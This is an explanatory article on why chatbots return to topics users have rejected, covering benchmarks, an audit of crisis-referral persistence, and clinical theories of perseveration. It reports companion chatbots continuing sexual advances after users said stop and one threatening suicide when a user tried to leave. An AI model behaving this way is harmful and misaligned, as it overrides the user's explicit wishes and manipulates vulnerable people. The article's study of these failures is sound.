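# Why language models return to a topic after the user has rejected it

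## What counts as returning to a rejected topic

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes bring up a subject again after the user has told them to drop it. Clinicians call a similar failure in people perseveration. In chatbots it is usually a small annoyance, but it is more serious when the subject is a bereavement or a diagnosis. It is also puzzling, because the chatbot has often explicitly agreed to drop the subject.

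In an invented example, a user asks for help with a CV and mentions in passing that the job search has been stressful. The assistant rewrites the opening paragraph and suggests ten minutes of meditation a day for the stress. The user tells it to drop the meditation and stick to the CV, and the assistant agrees. Over the next two turns, it fixes some dates and then rewords a line about a warehouse job. The user then asks for a shorter education section. The assistant shortens it and adds that a brief meditation before sending applications can help with nerves.

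That last reply is clearly flawed, but identifying the flaw takes some care, because an assistant might have mentioned meditation to a stressed job hunter at that point even if it had never come up before.

### How a chatbot reads a conversation

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model therefore conditions on its own earlier output as well as the prompt, as *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) points out. Its context is all the text it reads before writing its next reply, including the user's messages and its own earlier replies.

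By default, the model carries nothing from one turn to the next except the text of the conversation. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's software sends the full conversation with each request. OpenAI describes its text generation requests in the same way. It can also store the conversation for the developer, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input. So when the user asks about the education section, the model reads the suggestion of meditation again, along with the rejection and the agreement. The format doesn't delete a suggestion when the user rejects it, though the harness (the software around the model that assembles its context) may shorten or summarise old turns when a conversation gets long.

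Anthropic also lets developers insert assistant messages that Claude never wrote, so a researcher running an experiment can choose the exact wording of a suggestion or an agreement and observe what Claude does next.

The model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. At each position, an attention layer weights every earlier token by how well it matches the current position, then blends in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. A word from forty lines back can therefore influence the next word as directly as a word from the previous line. No built-in rule lowers the weight on a topic because a later sentence rejected it, so if a model does discount rejected material, it learned to do so in training.

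A language model's behavior as an assistant also comes from training. A model trained only to predict text continues text, and whether the continuation is a helpful answer is partly luck. In a stage called post-training, developers train it further on example instructions with suitable replies, and on people's preferences or other rewards. The habits of offering wellbeing advice to a stressed user and answering a correction with "understood" presumably come largely from this stage.

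Researchers can measure how likely a model is to write a word, even if the word never appears, by reading its log-probability. This is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the word, measured in nats. A word that is certain to appear has a log-probability of 0, and any less likely word has a negative one. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives an example in which a log-probability of −4.82 corresponds to a probability of about 0.8%. Differences between log-probabilities matter more than their absolute levels. If a change to the conversation raises the log-probability of "meditation" by 0.7 nats, the model has become about twice as likely to write it.

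### The conditions

A reply is a candidate for a return when it raises a topic that the user has rejected and not reopened, and that the user's new request does not need. For such replies to count as returns, the topic must also come up more often across a set of conversations than its baseline rate, which is how often it would come up in the same conversations if nobody had raised or rejected it.

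The rejection has to be explicit. A user who ignores the advice about meditation and asks about dates has not rejected anything. It also has to leave the topic without force, a point that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, build their benchmark around. They separate what a conversation has mentioned from what remains in effect. In one of their examples a user is buying four bags, floats the idea of two, and then decides against it. The bill should stay at $300. A model that answers $150 has treated a mentioned number as a live one. (There the user made the proposal, whereas in the CV case the assistant did. The definition covers both, though the causes could differ.)

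Reopening takes the user's own words. "What was that about meditation?" does it. A sigh about the job market does not.

The hardest condition to apply is need, or whether the user's new request requires the rejected topic. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) makes this easy to judge by splicing unrelated conversations together, so that no earlier turn is relevant after each join, or "pivot". Its over-carry rate is the share of pivots at which the model, when asked to list the relevant earlier turns, lists at least one. Real conversations seldom break so neatly. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) classified user turns in real chat logs and found that 36.4% were largely self-contained. The others depend on something earlier, as the request about the education section depends on the CV but not on the meditation. A request therefore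 meets the condition only if it needs the rejected topic itself, not just some other part of the conversation.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) offers a scale for how relevant a stored user preference is to a request. A liking for Sichuan cooking is irrelevant to a question about the weather and may or may not be relevant to a food order, while vegetarianism is relevant to every food order. Once a user has rejected a topic, only a case like the vegetarian one should count as need, because the user has asked to do without the topic even where it might be useful.

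It is easy to neglect measuring how often a model mentions a topic when it hasn't been told to avoid it, but leaving out this baseline can reverse the conclusion. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) measured how often chatbots mentioned a topic with and without an instruction to avoid it. Without the instruction, the topic came up in about a third of test conversations, because the researchers had written those conversations to lead towards it. With the instruction, GPT-4 still mentioned the topic 13% of the time. That is disobedience in about one conversation in eight, but it is also 20 percentage points below GPT-4's baseline. OpenHermes-7B, a small open model, mentioned the topic slightly more often when told to avoid it, going from 33% to 36%. These models are old now, but the comparison is still the right one to make.

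In the CV example, suppose meditation appears beside the education section in 3 of a hundred runs with both the suggestion and the rejection removed, and in 12 of a hundred with both included. The conversation then accounts for about nine of the twelve mentions, though we can't tell which nine. If the second figure were also 3, the user could still fairly complain that the request had no effect. But there would be no evidence that the earlier talk about meditation made the model more likely to mention it, which is what a theory of returns has to explain. A model that follows rejections should mention meditation less often than the baseline of 3 runs, with the number approaching zero.

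An experiment that removes both the suggestion and the rejection can't show which of them caused the effect, or whether the extra turns alone did. Chen and colleagues controlled for the extra turns. In one version of each task, the user proposes a change and then rejects it; in another, the user spends the same number of messages on clarifications that change nothing. Across eight recent models, mean accuracy was 55.4% with no interruption, 51.0% after the clarifications and 47.4% after the rejected proposal. The extra turns therefore accounted for 4.4 points of the 8-point drop, and the proposal and its rejection accounted for the other 3.6.

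Accuracy doesn't measure how often models return to rejected content. But the researchers also looked at answers from ten models that were right in the uninterrupted version and wrong after the rejection, and 59.6% of those contained the rejected content. This is good evidence of returns in the strict sense, because such content should rarely appear otherwise. Few models would compute with two bags if nobody had proposed two. A mention of meditation in a conversation about stress is much weaker evidence, because the topic could easily come up anyway.

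### Hard cases

If the assistant had answered the rejection with "Sorry about the meditation, I'll stick to the CV," that would not count as a return, because the user had just named the topic and an acknowledgement more or less has to mention what it acknowledges. The same apology added to the education section three turns later would count, because by then only the assistant is still talking about meditation. Automatic counts can easily miss this difference. Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 look for "any direct or indirect mention" of the forbidden topic. Their own illustration includes a chatbot that apologises for being unable to answer questions about American universities and offers help with British ones. Read strictly, the grading rule counts that reply as a failure.

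Suppose the user asks, some turns after rejecting meditation, how to stay calm before an interview. Meditation is an ordinary answer, but the user has reopened the topic of stress, not meditation, and there is plenty of other decent advice about interview nerves. On the strict reading of need, mentioning meditation is still a return. Some graders will reasonably disagree. The baseline helps with such cases, because an assistant that had not discussed meditation earlier would also suggest it fairly often, and the excess over that rate may be small.

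As the interview question also shows, a user can reject a suggestion while leaving the subject open. After "Drop the meditation," a model can still mention taking a walk, but recommending a mindfulness app would repeat the old suggestion under another name. *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a study of a planning agent called PITCH, describes an in-between case. PITCH had proposed that the user block out time for focused work. It acknowledged the user's situation, then changed only the timing of its proposal, asking, "How about blocking a distraction-free time later when you're feeling better?" The user left the conversation.

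Whether a chatbot appears to return to a rejected topic can depend on how broadly the rejection is interpreted. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user disclose suicidal thoughts, decline referrals to outside help, and then ask to talk about medieval history instead. They counted any later recommendation to contact a person or service as a renewed referral. Gemini 3.7 Flash renewed the referral in 99.3% of conversations but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-5.6 Luna's safety questions count as returns if the user rejected the whole subject, as "Can we talk about something else?" suggests, but not if the user rejected only the referral.

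That study also covers the case where the user may be in danger. If the user had said something new and alarming during the conversation about medieval history, the reply would have needed to address the old subject, and the third condition would not have been met. The script included no such message, so the renewed referrals count as returns. The odds of a renewed referral were about ten times higher after a disclosure of suicidal intent than after a passive wish to be dead. It seems better to call these referrals returns and leave open whether they were mistakes than to exempt good advice from the definition. If graders must first decide whether repeating the advice was right, their counts will reflect disagreements about ethics.

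### Neighbouring failures

A model caught in a word-for-word loop repeats the same phrase, which software can find by matching strings. A return to a rejected topic may not share any wording with the original or even name the topic ("a few quiet minutes with your eyes closed"). In a real conversation that Huang and colleagues reproduce, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE, instead. The model wrote the t-SNE code but kept a distance setting from the UMAP version, which introduced a bug. A search for "UMAP" could miss the leftover setting. *CompanionSafe* (2026) records a related lapse in which the model MiniMax-M3 wrote "Martha" into a voicemail script for a user who had insisted on "Mrs. Aldridge" and forbidden "Martha".

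Giving in to the user is closer to the opposite failure, because the assistant abandons something it should have kept. A low rate of returns can therefore mean either that a model respects rejections or that it gives in at the first objection. Among the 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested, those that stopped recommending outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80).

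Refusing a request, such as one to invent a qualification for the CV, also differs from returning to a rejected topic, because it withholds something the user wants rather than adding something the user does not want. A reply can do both if it gives the rejected topic as the reason for refusing.

The use of memories from other conversations is the behaviour most likely to be miscounted as returning to a rejected topic. Many assistants now store facts about their users, and the harness adds them to the context of later, unrelated conversations. *PersistBench* (2026) describes a user who nearly drowned while diving and now fears deep water. When asked for documentaries about deep-sea exploration, the model warned about the phobia. *OP-Bench* (2026) classes this kind of behaviour as irrelevant personalisation, which means inserting stored memories into a reply when the query does not call for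 them. It can be just as irritating as a return to a rejected topic, but it does not count as one because the user had not rejected anything.

A memory system might store "interested in meditation for stress" but lose the user's rejection of the topic, so that a week later the model suggests meditation again in a new conversation about a cover letter. To the user, this is the same fault as a model ignoring a rejection in its context. But here the context contains no rejection, so the explanation lies in what the harness saved. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, includes a pass-or-fail check on whether the output avoids topics the user recently disliked, rejected or asked not to use. The check is sensible for a product, but as a measure of returns it doesn't distinguish the two faults. Separating them would require a record of whether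 the rejection was still in the context when the model wrote its reply.

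## How often chatbots persist after a user says no

The most careful count of how often chatbots persist after a refusal comes from the October 2026 audit by Nepal and colleagues, in which a simulated user with suicidal thoughts declined outside help in 2,550 scripted conversations. Many people would want a chatbot to persist in that situation. There is less evidence about persistence that nobody would defend, and most of it comes from people who were upset enough to complain.

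### The audit of refused referrals

The researchers ran the same three-phase script 150 times on each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. In the first phase, the user disclosed suicidal thoughts using one of 15 openings that clinicians on the team had adapted from a standard severity scale. Five openings expressed a passive wish to be dead, five active thoughts of suicide, and five some intent to act. The chatbots referred the user to outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply.

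The user then declined, and declined again each time the next reply still contained a referral, up to ten times. The researchers defined persistence as the number of refusals after which a chatbot was still recommending outside help, so 0 means it stopped at the first refusal and 10 means it never stopped. In the third phase, the user asked, "Can we talk about something else?" and sent ten lines about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replied.

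Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest mean persistence, at 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest, at 9.94. Eight chatbots stopped making referrals at the first refusal at least half the time, but 27.4% of all conversations contained a referral after the tenth refusal. Flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent.

After the change of subject, the chatbots brought up the referral again in 53.6% of conversations. The rate again varied widely by chatbot, from 1.3% to 99.3%. The table gives Nepal and colleagues' results for eight of the 17 chatbots.

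| Chatbot | Conversations still containing a referral after ten refusals | Conversations with a referral after the change of subject | Replies asking about safety after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 54.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
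| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 34.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 76.0% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral at the first refusal in nearly every conversation, but brought it back in about three quarters of them after the user had changed the subject. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed roughly the reverse pattern, urging outside help in 43.9% of its replies while the user was refusing and almost never afterwards. A test that ended when the chatbot gave way would have missed both patterns.

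The researchers counted referrals generously to reach the 53.6% figure. They told the model that judged the replies to include passing reminders that a crisis line exists, and to answer yes when unsure. A single mention anywhere in the third phase was enough, so a chatbot that agreed to change the subject, added one reminder and then discussed castles for ten turns would count the same as one that repeated the number every time. Some of the renewed referrals may therefore be parting reminders, which are closer to an acknowledgement than to a return. The audit also had no comparison group in which the user accepted the referral before changing the subject, so it can't show whether refusing referrals made them more or less likely to come back.

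The severity of the user's disclosure made a modest difference while the user was refusing. Chatbots persisted through a mean of 3.01 refusals after a passive wish to be dead and 4.27 after a disclosure of intent, a difference of 1.26 after adjustment for the chatbot. Severity made much more difference after the change of subject, when referrals returned in 40.0% of conversations that had opened with a passive wish to be dead, 52.6% of those with active suicidal thoughts and 68.4% of those with intent.

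The adjusted odds ratio for intent against a passive wish was 10.07, compared with only about 3.2 when calculated from the pooled percentages. Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of its absence. The regression gives a larger ratio because it compares each chatbot with itself. Several chatbots renewed the referral almost always or almost never, whatever the user had disclosed, which narrows the gap between the pooled percentages. The other chatbots must have responded much more strongly to severity than those percentages suggest. In the pooled figures, a renewed referral was only about 1.7 times as likely after intent (68.4%) as after a passive wish (40.0%), not ten times as likely.

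The researchers tested two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in all five pairs. The drop was large only for OpenAI's two pairs, where mean persistence fell by about half. Both Claude pairs were already close to zero. In the third phase, newer versions were not consistently better at leaving the subject alone. Renewed referrals fell in three pairs but rose from 58.7% to 76.0% between Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 and from 78.7% to 82.7% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. The audit cannot show why the versions differ, though a change in training is an obvious possible cause.

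All of these results come from English conversations in which the user never explains or softens a refusal, and the models run without the extra instructions and safety layers that a consumer app may add.

### When persistence is right

Nepal and colleagues think it is hard to justify dropping the subject of help after one refusal. People in a suicidal crisis often turn help down at first, and those with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek it, which researchers call help negation. A first "no" is therefore weak evidence that help is unnecessary or will stay unwelcome. Gatekeeper training, which prepares lay people to respond to someone at risk, teaches them to persuade the person to accept help. A chatbot that stops referring the user to help also doesn't become neutral, because such chatbots tend to offer themselves as the user's support, as already noted.

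*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used simulated teenagers. The team ran each conversation until the chatbot suggested outside help, then continued it in two copies, with the teenager accepting in one and declining in the other. A language model graded the replies of 18 chatbots against 22 safety criteria that the team developed with clinicians. The failure rate on emotional dependence was 17.6 percentage points higher when the teenager declined, but the difference was only 1.6 points when a system prompt gave the user's age range and asked for extra care.

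Nine of those chatbots saved the reasoning they produced before replying. In about 6% of the cases the team examined, that reasoning identified a risk but then skipped or postponed a step the criteria required, almost always because the teenager had refused it. One trace reads, "Doesn't want to push counseling immediately since user already declined it." The grading model failed 68% of the replies that followed such reasoning. Yet these chatbots had noticed a refusal and acted on it, as a user who rejects meditation wants them to. The criteria require the step even when the teenager has refused it, so the result reflects a clinical judgement that chatbots should persist and is not separate evidence that persisting helps.

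Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the most persistent chatbots in the audit, urged outside help in 99.9% of its replies to refusals, but asked about the user's safety in only 2.0% and offered to go on talking in 0.7%. No two of its 1,491 non-empty replies were identical, so it was rewording the same recommendation rather than pasting in a fixed warning. Across all 17 chatbots, 8,818 replies to refusals urged the user to seek outside help, and only 173 of them (2.0%) asked what was getting in the way. Someone who has had a bad experience with a crisis line gains little from being given its number repeatedly. Repetition also risks making the user leave, as the user of the planning agent PITCH did over a much smaller matter.

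Neither side has evidence about outcomes, because the audit involved no real people and, according to Nepal and colleagues, nobody has tested which kinds of continued engagement lead people to seek help. Earlier programmes to encourage help-seeking improved people's attitudes towards it but, on average, did not improve their behaviour.

The scripted refusals turn down one suggestion, contacting somebody else. Several also ask for the conversation to continue ("I'd rather just keep talking to you"), and none asks the chatbot to stop talking about the danger, or even about help. This resolves part of the disagreement, because a chatbot could accept such a refusal and still ask what makes it hard to contact anyone. Gatekeeper training recommends asking this, but the chatbots hardly ever did.

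"Can we talk about something else?" comes closer to a request for silence, though it is mild and the user hasn't said how long the silence should last. If the user has disclosed an intent to act, one more question about safety still seems justified. A reminder attached to every answer about castles is much harder to defend, because it only repeats what the user has already heard and refused. The argument for persisting also depends on what is at stake, and a job hunter who has turned down meditation loses very little if the chatbot never mentions it again.

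### Companion apps

Persistence has no such defence in some cases from companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) examines complaints about Replika, one of the best known of these apps. The researchers collected 154,315 English reviews posted on Google Play between September 2017 and October 2023, removed the very short and the long ones, and kept the 35,105 with a negative tone. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Human annotators discarded 240 as false alarms, which left 800.

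The researchers classed 177 of the 800 reviews as persistent misbehaviour, meaning that Replika kept making sexual advances despite the user's discomfort or objections. Users wrote that the advances continued after they said "no" or "stop", mentioned a partner, or marked the replies down. Another code, which could apply to the same review, covered 85 complaints that the app's controls had failed. Some of those users had paid for a "sibling" or "mentor" setting to rule out romance.

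In these cases Replika failed to respect a rejection, but it may not have been returning to the topic in the strict sense, because it probably made sexual advances often anyway. In 79 reviews, users complained that it had turned sexual unusually early, sometimes in its first few messages, and 93 reviews described advances that led to an offer of a paid subscription. The app evidently raised sex with people who had never mentioned it. A user who received another advance after saying no may therefore have seen the app's ordinary behaviour, unaffected by the refusal. Complaints fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023, which also suggests that the advances came more from the product's design than from anything in a particular conversation.

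*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) includes a closer example of a chatbot agreeing to stop and then continuing. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman was describing an ordinary dinner when her Character.AI companion began making sexual remarks. She said that when she told it to stop, it apologised, and "then he would start doing the same weird stuff again." When another participant complained to her companion that it turned every topic towards sex, it replied that this was part of its nature.

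Some companions also resisted when users tried to leave. When the woman on Character.AI tried to end the relationship, the companion threatened suicide, which frightened her and made her wary of trying another. A different participant said goodbye to her Replika before deleting the app, and its reply made her wonder whether she should keep it. Chen and Hiniker interpret such behaviour as design that serves a company's interest in keeping its users. That is plausible, but interviews with users cannot establish what a company intended. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide and based it on a fictional character with a mental illness, so its possessiveness may have come from that role.

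Both studies are good evidence that chatbots sometimes persist after an explicit "no", but neither can show how often. The 177 reviews are about 0.5% of the negative reviews, but nobody knows how many conversations they are based on, or in how many of those the user objected to anything. A reviewer may have met the problem once or repeatedly, and other users will have deleted the app without writing a review. The count is also incomplete, because 317 of the 800 complaints were too vague to classify, and the annotators checked only the reviews that GPT-3.5 Turbo had flagged, so the count excludes any it missed in the full set. Complaints of harassment of every kind peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews, which is also a share of reviews, not of conversations.

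Interview studies have the same weakness and far fewer participants. Chen and Hiniker recruited through online communities and approached some people because they had already posted about their companions. Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of companions and role-play apps for *Before Bringing It Up*, and they state that these accounts do not estimate how common anything is. One participant described a companion that kept steering back to the details of a painful experience despite attempts to move on. Another reported unwelcome incidents involving the chatbot's memory "every three or four days", but this is one person's impression and includes memory faults other than returning to rejected topics.

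### The missing rate for everyday conversation

No published study appears to have counted both how often users explicitly reject a topic in ordinary conversations and how often the chatbot later raises it again unprompted. Both counts are needed to calculate an everyday rate.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) comes close to measuring how often chatbots persist. It sampled about 1,800 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and found 395 proposals by the assistant. It classified how the user responded to each, with rejection as one of the categories. Explicit acceptance was rare, at 7.3%. But the classification does not show whether the assistant later made the same proposal again. It also leaves out advice for the user to carry out, such as a suggestion to meditate.

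Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,875 real conversations with a commercial chatbot for *Hy-MultiTurn*, a benchmark from Tencent and Peking University, and found a substantive fault in 1,354. Just under half of the faulty conversations fitted one of six recurring types, such as forgetting an early constraint or using a value the user had since revised. Returning to a rejected topic is not among the six. Even if it were, the figures would not give an everyday rate, because the team sampled conversations already suspected of going wrong. The over-carry rate that Sinha and colleagues use does not measure persistence after a rejection either, because it comes from synthetic dialogues in which the user moves on without rejecting anything.

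The closest measurement of how often models return to a rejected idea comes from an experiment without a user. In *Visible but Not Avoided* (Chen, Chen and Vong, 2026), three open models tried to improve a phone-operating agent by choosing one of 40 possible edits in each of 30 rounds. Software tested each edit, discarded it unless accuracy rose by more than two percentage points, and added the result to a history that the model read before choosing again. Between 28% and 63% of the valid proposals repeated an edit that the software had already tested on the same version of the agent. In half of the runs, the history showed only the last eight results, so the models sometimes repeated edits whose rejection they could no longer see.

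Those percentages are weak evidence about chat, where a person does the rejecting and there is no fixed menu to choose from. But the study suggests that the measured rate of returns in chat could depend on which topics are rejected. When the researchers showed the models a list of rejected edits picked mostly at random, two of the three models never chose one and the third rarely did. In their own runs, the models chose edits shown as rejected at a rate that was on average 32 percentage points higher. The difference was that the rejected edits were now mostly ones the models had picked themselves, and the models still favoured those edits when the researchers deleted the history. Users also mostly reject what a chatbot has chosen to suggest, so a test that forbids arbitrary topics could make returns look much rarer than they are.

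## What clinicians mean by perseveration, and how they explain it

The word perseveration entered medicine in the 1890s to describe patients' repetition of a word or movement after the reason for it had passed. Clinicians now apply it to ideas and rules as well, and they have several competing explanations for it. Most of these explanations, though not devised for chatbots, imply fairly definite predictions about when a chatbot will return to a rejected topic.

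### Three kinds of perseveration

The usual classification comes from Sandson and Albert, who in 1984 distinguished stuck-in-set, recurrent and continuous perseveration.

In stuck-in-set perseveration, a person keeps using a category or an approach after the task has changed. For instance, a patient sorting cards by colour continues to sort by colour after the examiner says this is wrong.

In recurrent perseveration, a person repeats an earlier response while trying to answer a later question. *Perseveration happens!* (2007), an essay in the journal *Aphasiology*, describes D.W., a man whose stroke had left him with good comprehension but severe trouble finding words. When the examiner showed him a picture of a toothbrush, he said "pepper". He denied that it was pepper, and he recognised "toothbrush" as soon as the examiner offered the word. When the examiner asked him again what it was,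 he said "pepper" twice more, followed by "No! I did it again."

Continuous perseveration is a failure to stop. A patient asked to clap three times may carry on clapping. Parr (2020), in *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)*, connects this example with frontal damage that leaves an action running once it has begun. *Perseveration Found in a Human Drawing Task* describes patients with damage on the right side of the brain who drew hands with six fingers, which looks like a similar failure.

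The CV dialogue is closest to the recurrent kind. The assistant changed task, fixing the dates and rewording the warehouse line without mentioning stress, but then suggested meditation again in answer to a request about something else. If it had dropped meditation but gone on to recommend breathing exercises, a walk and an early night, the dialogue would look more like stuck-in-set perseveration, because the assistant would still be addressing the user's stress. Word-for-word loops resemble the continuous kind.

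It matters which kind is the better match, because Sandson and Albert proposed a different cause for each. They attributed stuck-in-set perseveration to poor executive control (planning and monitoring one's own behaviour), recurrent perseveration to memory traces that stay too strong after use, and continuous perseveration to a fault in motor output.

The boundaries between these kinds are not firm. Sandson and Albert linked the continuous kind to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, but *Perseveration Found in a Human Drawing Task* cites work linking it to damage in the right hemisphere. In *We Move or Are We Moved?*, Virameteekul and Bhidayasiri (2022) note that clinicians still have not agreed on a classification. They also describe an older division by the neurologist Hugo Liepmann, which covers patients who cannot release a handshake and patients who draw the same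 loop over and over.

### The card-sorting test

Set-shifting means giving up one rule or focus for another when feedback or instructions change. Much of the evidence about it comes from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Four key cards stay in view throughout, showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. On each trial, the person receives a new card and matches it to one of the four by colour, shape or number. The examiner says whether the match was correct but not which rule applies. After a run of correct matches, the examiner changes the rule without warning.

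In *The future of neuropsychology is digital, theory-driven, and Bayesian*, Schmerwitz and Kopp (2024) illustrate the test with a run of four trials. The version below follows the same pattern with invented cards. The person sorts by shape every time, but the rule changes from shape to colour after the first card.

| New card | Key card chosen | Feedback | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two yellow triangles | One red triangle | Correct | Shape is still the rule |
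| Four red stars | Two green stars | Incorrect | The rule has changed, but the person had no way of knowing |
| Three blue stars | Two green stars | Incorrect | Perseverative error, with the same shape and key card as before |
| Two red circles | Four blue circles | Incorrect | Perseverative error, with a new shape and key card |

A perseverative error is a response that follows the old rule after feedback has shown that rule to be wrong. The mistake on the second card doesn't count, because it is how the person learns that the rule has changed.

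Many of the 64 cards in the full pack are ambiguous, so Kopp, Al-Hafez and Steinke (2023), in *Habits, Goals, and Behavioral Signs of Cognitive Perseveration on Wisconsin Card-Sorting Tasks*, used only the 24 that are not. Each of these 24 cards matches one key card by colour, another by shape and a third by number, so a person's choice always shows which rule they used.

### Failed supervision of routine behaviour

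In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) proposed that people carry out most of their behaviour using schemas, which are stored routines for actions such as braking or changing gear. A schema's activation rises when the situation matches its trigger. Active schemas inhibit one another, and a schema takes control when its activation passes a threshold, all without deliberate attention.

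People need deliberate attention when a task is new or dangerous, or when they have to resist a habit. Norman and Shallice called the mechanism behind it the supervisory attentional system. It can only raise or lower the activation of schemas, not select an action directly, and activation returns to its normal level when attention moves elsewhere. One of the two researchers, for example, had decided not to take another bite of a very rich dessert but ate it when his attention lapsed for a moment.

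According to this theory, supervision is always weak in patients with frontal lobe damage. If one schema is much stronger than its rivals, it controls the patient's behavior even when it is the wrong one. Norman and Shallice cite psychologist Brenda Milner's 1964 finding that such patients tend to keep sorting by the old rule even when the examiner tells them they are wrong. If several schemas are about equally strong, the same weakness makes the patient distractible. A single fault can therefore produce two seemingly opposite symptoms, and frontal patients do show both.

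In a language model, the counterpart of supervision would be whatever influence the rejection has on later replies, and the habit would be the advice that training has made likely when a user mentions stress. The model should then return to rejected topics more often when the user's new request is demanding, and mostly to topics it tends to raise anyway. Models that often return to rejected topics should also be easily distracted by other irrelevant text. This last prediction best distinguishes the theory from its rivals, which give no particular reason to expect the two failures together.

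However, a lapse in supervision would not be enough to cause returns in the strict sense. If the rejection merely stopped having any effect, meditation should come up only at its baseline rate, so something must also have made the topic more likely than before. Norman and Shallice suggest that in people, a schema's threshold may fall with use, which would make a routine easier to set off once it has run. A model would need some equivalent, such as a tendency to repeat what its context already contains.

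### Old responses that outlast their use

Cohen and Dehaene (1998), in *Competition between past and present*, explain recurrent perseveration without invoking a supervisor. They studied the naming errors of three patients with damage at different stages between seeing an object and saying its name. One patient's errors included whole words from earlier trials, another's included single speech sounds, and the third's included visual features of earlier pictures. Because anyone who makes enough errors will sometimes repeat an earlier word by chance, they also developed statistical tests to check that the repetitions were more frequent than chance would produce. A baseline rate serves the same purpose in a study of chatbots.

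In all three patients, the probability that an error repeated something from an earlier trial fell exponentially with the number of trials in between, meaning that each extra trial cut the probability by the same proportion. If 20% of a patient's errors repeated something from the previous trial and 10% repeated something from two trials back, about 5% would repeat something from three trials back. Cohen and Dehaene infer that each response leaves behind activity that gradually fades. Normally the current input is strong enough to override this activity, but when damage deprives a stage of processing of its normal input, the old activity determines the response.

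D.W.'s case mostly fits this account. He perseverated when naming pictures, repeating words or reading aloud, the abilities his stroke had impaired, but never when pointing to the picture that matched a spoken word. *Perseveration happens!* contrasts the idea of weakened input with two older explanations, that patients fail to inhibit a response they have already used or that its activity fades too slowly. Neither explains as easily why perseveration would appear only in the impaired abilities.

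But D.W. also produced "paper" and similar-sounding words such as "pepper" over about half a year of testing. Activity that fades within a few trials cannot explain that. Some researchers think certain patients have a default form they fall back on whenever they cannot find a word. In a chatbot, the equivalent would be a topic with a high baseline rate.

Applied to a language model, Cohen and Dehaene's theory predicts that the model will return to a topic less often the longer it goes unmentioned, with the rate falling by a constant proportion each turn. It also predicts more returns after a vague request, such as "Anything else I should do?", than after a precise one, and more on tasks that the model does badly. The prediction about fading is less certain, because attention can give a distant word as much weight as a recent one. The other two predictions concern weak input and could hold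 even if nothing fades.

Healthy people also carry something over from one task to the next. In 1994, Allport, Styles and Hsieh argued that the settings for a task, such as what to look for and how to respond, stay partly active after a person switches to another task and interfere with it. They called this task-set inertia. In an earlier experiment that Norman and Shallice cite, McLean and Shulman (1978) directed people's attention to a possible signal, then distracted them, and also found that some bias towards the signal remained.

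In this theory, a way of working persists rather than a particular word or idea. An assistant that had been giving wellbeing advice should therefore tend to give more of it, whether or not it mentions meditation, and the effect should be greatest immediately after the user changes the subject. The CV dialogue doesn't fit well, because the assistant wrote two clean replies before it returned to meditation. For the theory to explain that return, something in the request about the education section would have to have revived the earlier task. An experiment on this theory should count all stress advice, since counting only mentions of meditation could miss most of the carry-over.

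### Trouble with what used to be irrelevant

Someone may fail to switch rules because they keep following the old rule, or because they keep ignoring the feature that the new rule depends on. *The rat's not for turning* (Nilsson, Alsiö and colleagues, 2015), a review of research on people and other animals, calls the first problem perseverance and the second learned irrelevance. For example, people sorting by shape learn that colour is irrelevant, and may go on ignoring it after it has become the rule. The two problems are easy to confuse in an ordinary sorting test, because someone who is ignoring colour still has to sort by something, and may use shape.

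Experimenters can separate the two by replacing part of the material. If they remove the dimension that used to be correct and the person still struggles, attachment to that dimension cannot be the reason. Using this approach in 1993, Owen and colleagues found that patients with frontal lobe damage had trouble leaving the old dimension, while patients with Parkinson's disease had trouble taking up one they had learned to ignore.

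A model with the second problem would make poor use of anything that the earlier conversation had marked as irrelevant. This hardly applies to the CV example, where the CV was the subject all along. It would apply if the user had first told the assistant to leave the education section alone and later asked for help with it. To test whether an earlier topic was interfering, a researcher could delete it from the conversation and see whether the model still handled the new request badly.

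### Knowing the rule and breaking it

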